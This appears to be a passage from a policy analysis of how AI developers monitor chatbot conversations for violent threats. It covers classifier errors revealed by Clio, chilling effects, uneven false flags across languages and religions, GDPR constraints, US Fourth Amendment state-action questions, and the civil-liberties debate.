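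Clio can also help reduce intrusion by revealing other systems' mistakes. The researchers compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers with a second model's rating of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers had often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, harmless programming questions related to security, and the fighting statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They had also missed some harmful content, including many translations of sexual material. The second model could be wrong too, particularly where it had the same weaknesses as the classifiers, but anyone can recognise that a cluster of flagged CVs is a mistake.

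### Whether monitoring makes people say less

Monitoring can discourage people from lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect. For chatbots, the evidence is mostly fears that people report. One participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". Women in the reproductive health study worried about surveillance and prosecution. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) found users uneasy about companies disclosing chats to governments. Christakis argues in the first part of his study, published in March 2026, that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some people to censor themselves and others to reveal too much.

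None of this measures how much people have stopped telling chatbots. The survey by Tran and colleagues even suggests that people are not holding back, since many who considered their chats sensitive and doubted that they would stay private still discussed their health.

The same survey suggests that users may not accept monitoring just because its purpose is good. Each participant judged 30 invented cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with a recipient such as a hospital or government agency, for a purpose such as advertising or fighting terrorism. Asking for consent, making the chats anonymous and removing personal details affected how acceptable people found the sharing, but the recipient and purpose had no detectable effect. The cases were about sharing data with outsiders rather than scanning by OpenAI itself, and 300 people may be too few to reveal a small effect.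 Still, the result suggests that developers would gain more trust by using code numbers and limiting access than by repeating that monitoring helps stop terrorists.

Older research on state surveillance and social media comes closer to measuring behaviour. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell significantly, as did Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries. Findings from Hong Kong are mixed. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study in which Twitter users there deleted old posts and avoided politics after a new national security law. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, cites a survey of 504 residents that found no direct effect on what people said on Facebook.

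Festic and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks, they sent each person up to 19 prompts, a random selection of which described how companies and states collect data. People felt less comfortable about searching, giving opinions and disclosing information when they had just read such a description. Those who read more descriptions were not reliably less comfortable than those who read fewer. Reminders of monitoring therefore seem to cause a small, passing discomfort, at least in a democracy with strong privacy laws. The experiment did not measure what people went on to do.

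These findings may not carry over to chatbots, because Wikipedia readers in 2013 feared a government, while ChatGPT users may think mainly about the company monitoring them, or not think about monitoring at all. OpenAI could settle much of this by using its own records to count conversations about terrorism, drugs or abortion in the weeks before and after 26 August 2025, as the Wikipedia study did with page views. A tool like Clio could do the counting without anyone reading the chats.

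### Who gets flagged by mistake

Monitoring may wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages in English and 0.3 per cent in Arabic, and its errors are independent. After 100 harmless messages, an English speaker has about a 10 per cent chance of having been flagged at least once, and an Arabic speaker about a 26 per cent chance. Even a classifier that works equally well in both languages will flag researchers and activists more often than other users, because they discuss violence more.

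There is almost no public evidence on how chatbot monitoring treats Muslims or Arabic speakers. The monitoring errors that Clio revealed concern CVs, programming and games. Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio sorts conversations accurately in many languages, but sorting topics is a different task from recognising threats. Anthropic tests whether mentioning a person's religion or race biases Claude's answers on subjects such as jobs and healthcare, but fair answers don't prove that the classifier that monitors conversations is fair.

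In 2021 researchers asked GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue a sentence that began with two Muslims walking into a place. It wrote something violent in 66 of 100 attempts, far more often than for other religious groups. Developers have since done a great deal to reduce such associations, but many classifiers are themselves language models and may still have some of them.

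Social media companies have moderated extremist content for longer than AI developers have, and they have removed legitimate speech in the process. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, and found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content compared with Hebrew. In one case a contractor copied a terrorist group's name from an American government list, and Instagram hid the hashtag for the al-Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board reported that the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms, although it has several meanings and is also a common name. Activists were also affected in 2017, when YouTube's automated systems took down thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria, some of them possible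 evidence of war crimes.

A chatbot developer that uses the same lists and word-matching could easily repeat these mistakes. Fewer people would notice, because a false flag on a private chat isn't publicly visible the way a missing hashtag is.

Developers could test fairly cheaply whether their monitoring wrongly flags some groups more than others. They could write pairs of harmless conversations that differ in one respect, such as whether the user mentions a mosque or a church, and compare how often each gets flagged. This wouldn't require recording any real user's religion. They could also have fluent speakers check a sample of real flags in each language and publish the share that were wrong.

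### European data protection law

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more data than it needs and to keep the data no longer than necessary. OpenAI and Google base most of their monitoring for abuse on "legitimate interests". This basis applies only if the company's aim is lawful, the processing is necessary to achieve it, and the users' rights do not outweigh that aim.

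Preventing attacks is a lawful aim, but necessity is harder to show because it depends on whether something less intrusive would work about as well. If a developer could catch nearly as many attackers by keeping dismissed flags for 90 days, it would have trouble justifying keeping them for two years. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps records of banned accounts. This is not automatically unlawful, since a company may publish the criteria it uses to set a retention period instead of the period itself, but it must still be able to justify how long it keeps each kind of record.

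The most awkward rule is that a legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The company also needs one of a short list of further grounds, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. The EU's highest court has interpreted these categories broadly to include information from which someone could infer a person's beliefs. A system that looks for support for violent extremism analyses religious and political opinions almost by design. Developers might avoid some of the difficulty by looking for threats and practical preparation instead of ideas, which would probably also improve detection.

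The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Whether losing a chatbot account is serious enough may depend on what the person used it for, but human review before a ban would reduce the legal risk.

Governments face limits too. In 2020 the same court ruled that a state may order automated analysis of everyone's phone and internet traffic records only when it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security, and only with independent review. Those records show who contacted whom and when. A law requiring companies to scan the contents of every chat would be more intrusive, so it would presumably have to pass a test at least as strict.

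### When a company acts for the American state

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches its users' conversations for its own reasons, so OpenAI can scan them without a warrant and give what it finds to the police, subject to the disclosure laws.

The position changes if the company is really acting for the state. Courts look at how far the government required, encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company had its own purpose for it. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railway companies to test workers for drugs. It treated the tests as government searches because the authorities had done so much to encourage them.

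This could make compulsory scanning counterproductive. If Congress required developers to search every chat for signs of terrorism, a defendant could argue that the developer had carried out a government search without a warrant. If the court agreed, it might exclude the chats from the trial, and perhaps other evidence the police found through them. Congress avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material, which companies must report but need not look for. A law on violent threats could follow the same model.

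Government pressure short of a law is harder to assess. Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to AI companies asking for human review of dangerous conversations. Such a request probably doesn't make a company the state's agent, especially if the company has its own reasons to keep murderers off its service. A threat to prosecute companies that refused would come closer to doing so.

Whether a developer's staff read a chat before investigators do can also affect its use as evidence. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that an investigator had conducted an unlawful search by opening a user's email attachments without a warrant. Google's software had matched the attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had looked at them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. Having staff read a conversation before referring it therefore makes the evidence more likely to be admissible,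 and it also protects the user against a careless report.

### Civil liberties and public safety

Civil-liberties critics object to searching everyone to catch a handful, and expect the search to grow. In August 2025, OpenAI's critics predicted that the company would be pressed to report more kinds of behaviour. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals and begun alerting some teenagers' parents. Both changes have reasonable explanations, but nothing in the technology prevents further expansion. With a little retraining, a classifier that finds people planning violence could find people planning a strike or an abortion, and a government could demand the results.

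Supporters of monitoring can answer that a chatbot's developer has a responsibility that a phone company, which only carries other people's messages, doesn't, because the developer's model takes part in the conversation and may be helping with an attack. The developer's computers also have to process every word to produce an answer. On this view, a classifier that processes the same words without storing them harms nobody, and the intrusion begins when a person opens the chat.

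That is a good argument for automatic scanning, but it doesn't justify every step that follows a flag. The harm from human reading, long storage and police visits falls largely on people flagged by mistake, so a developer that wants to scan everyone should be especially strict about those steps.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is a powerful example for public-safety advocates, but scanning more conversations or keeping them longer would not have corrected OpenAI's failure to act on information it already had. Its system had flagged the shooter's account, and its staff had reviewed it. OpenAI also missed the shooter's second account, which is a reason to keep enough data to recognise people banned for violence, but not to keep more data about everyone else.
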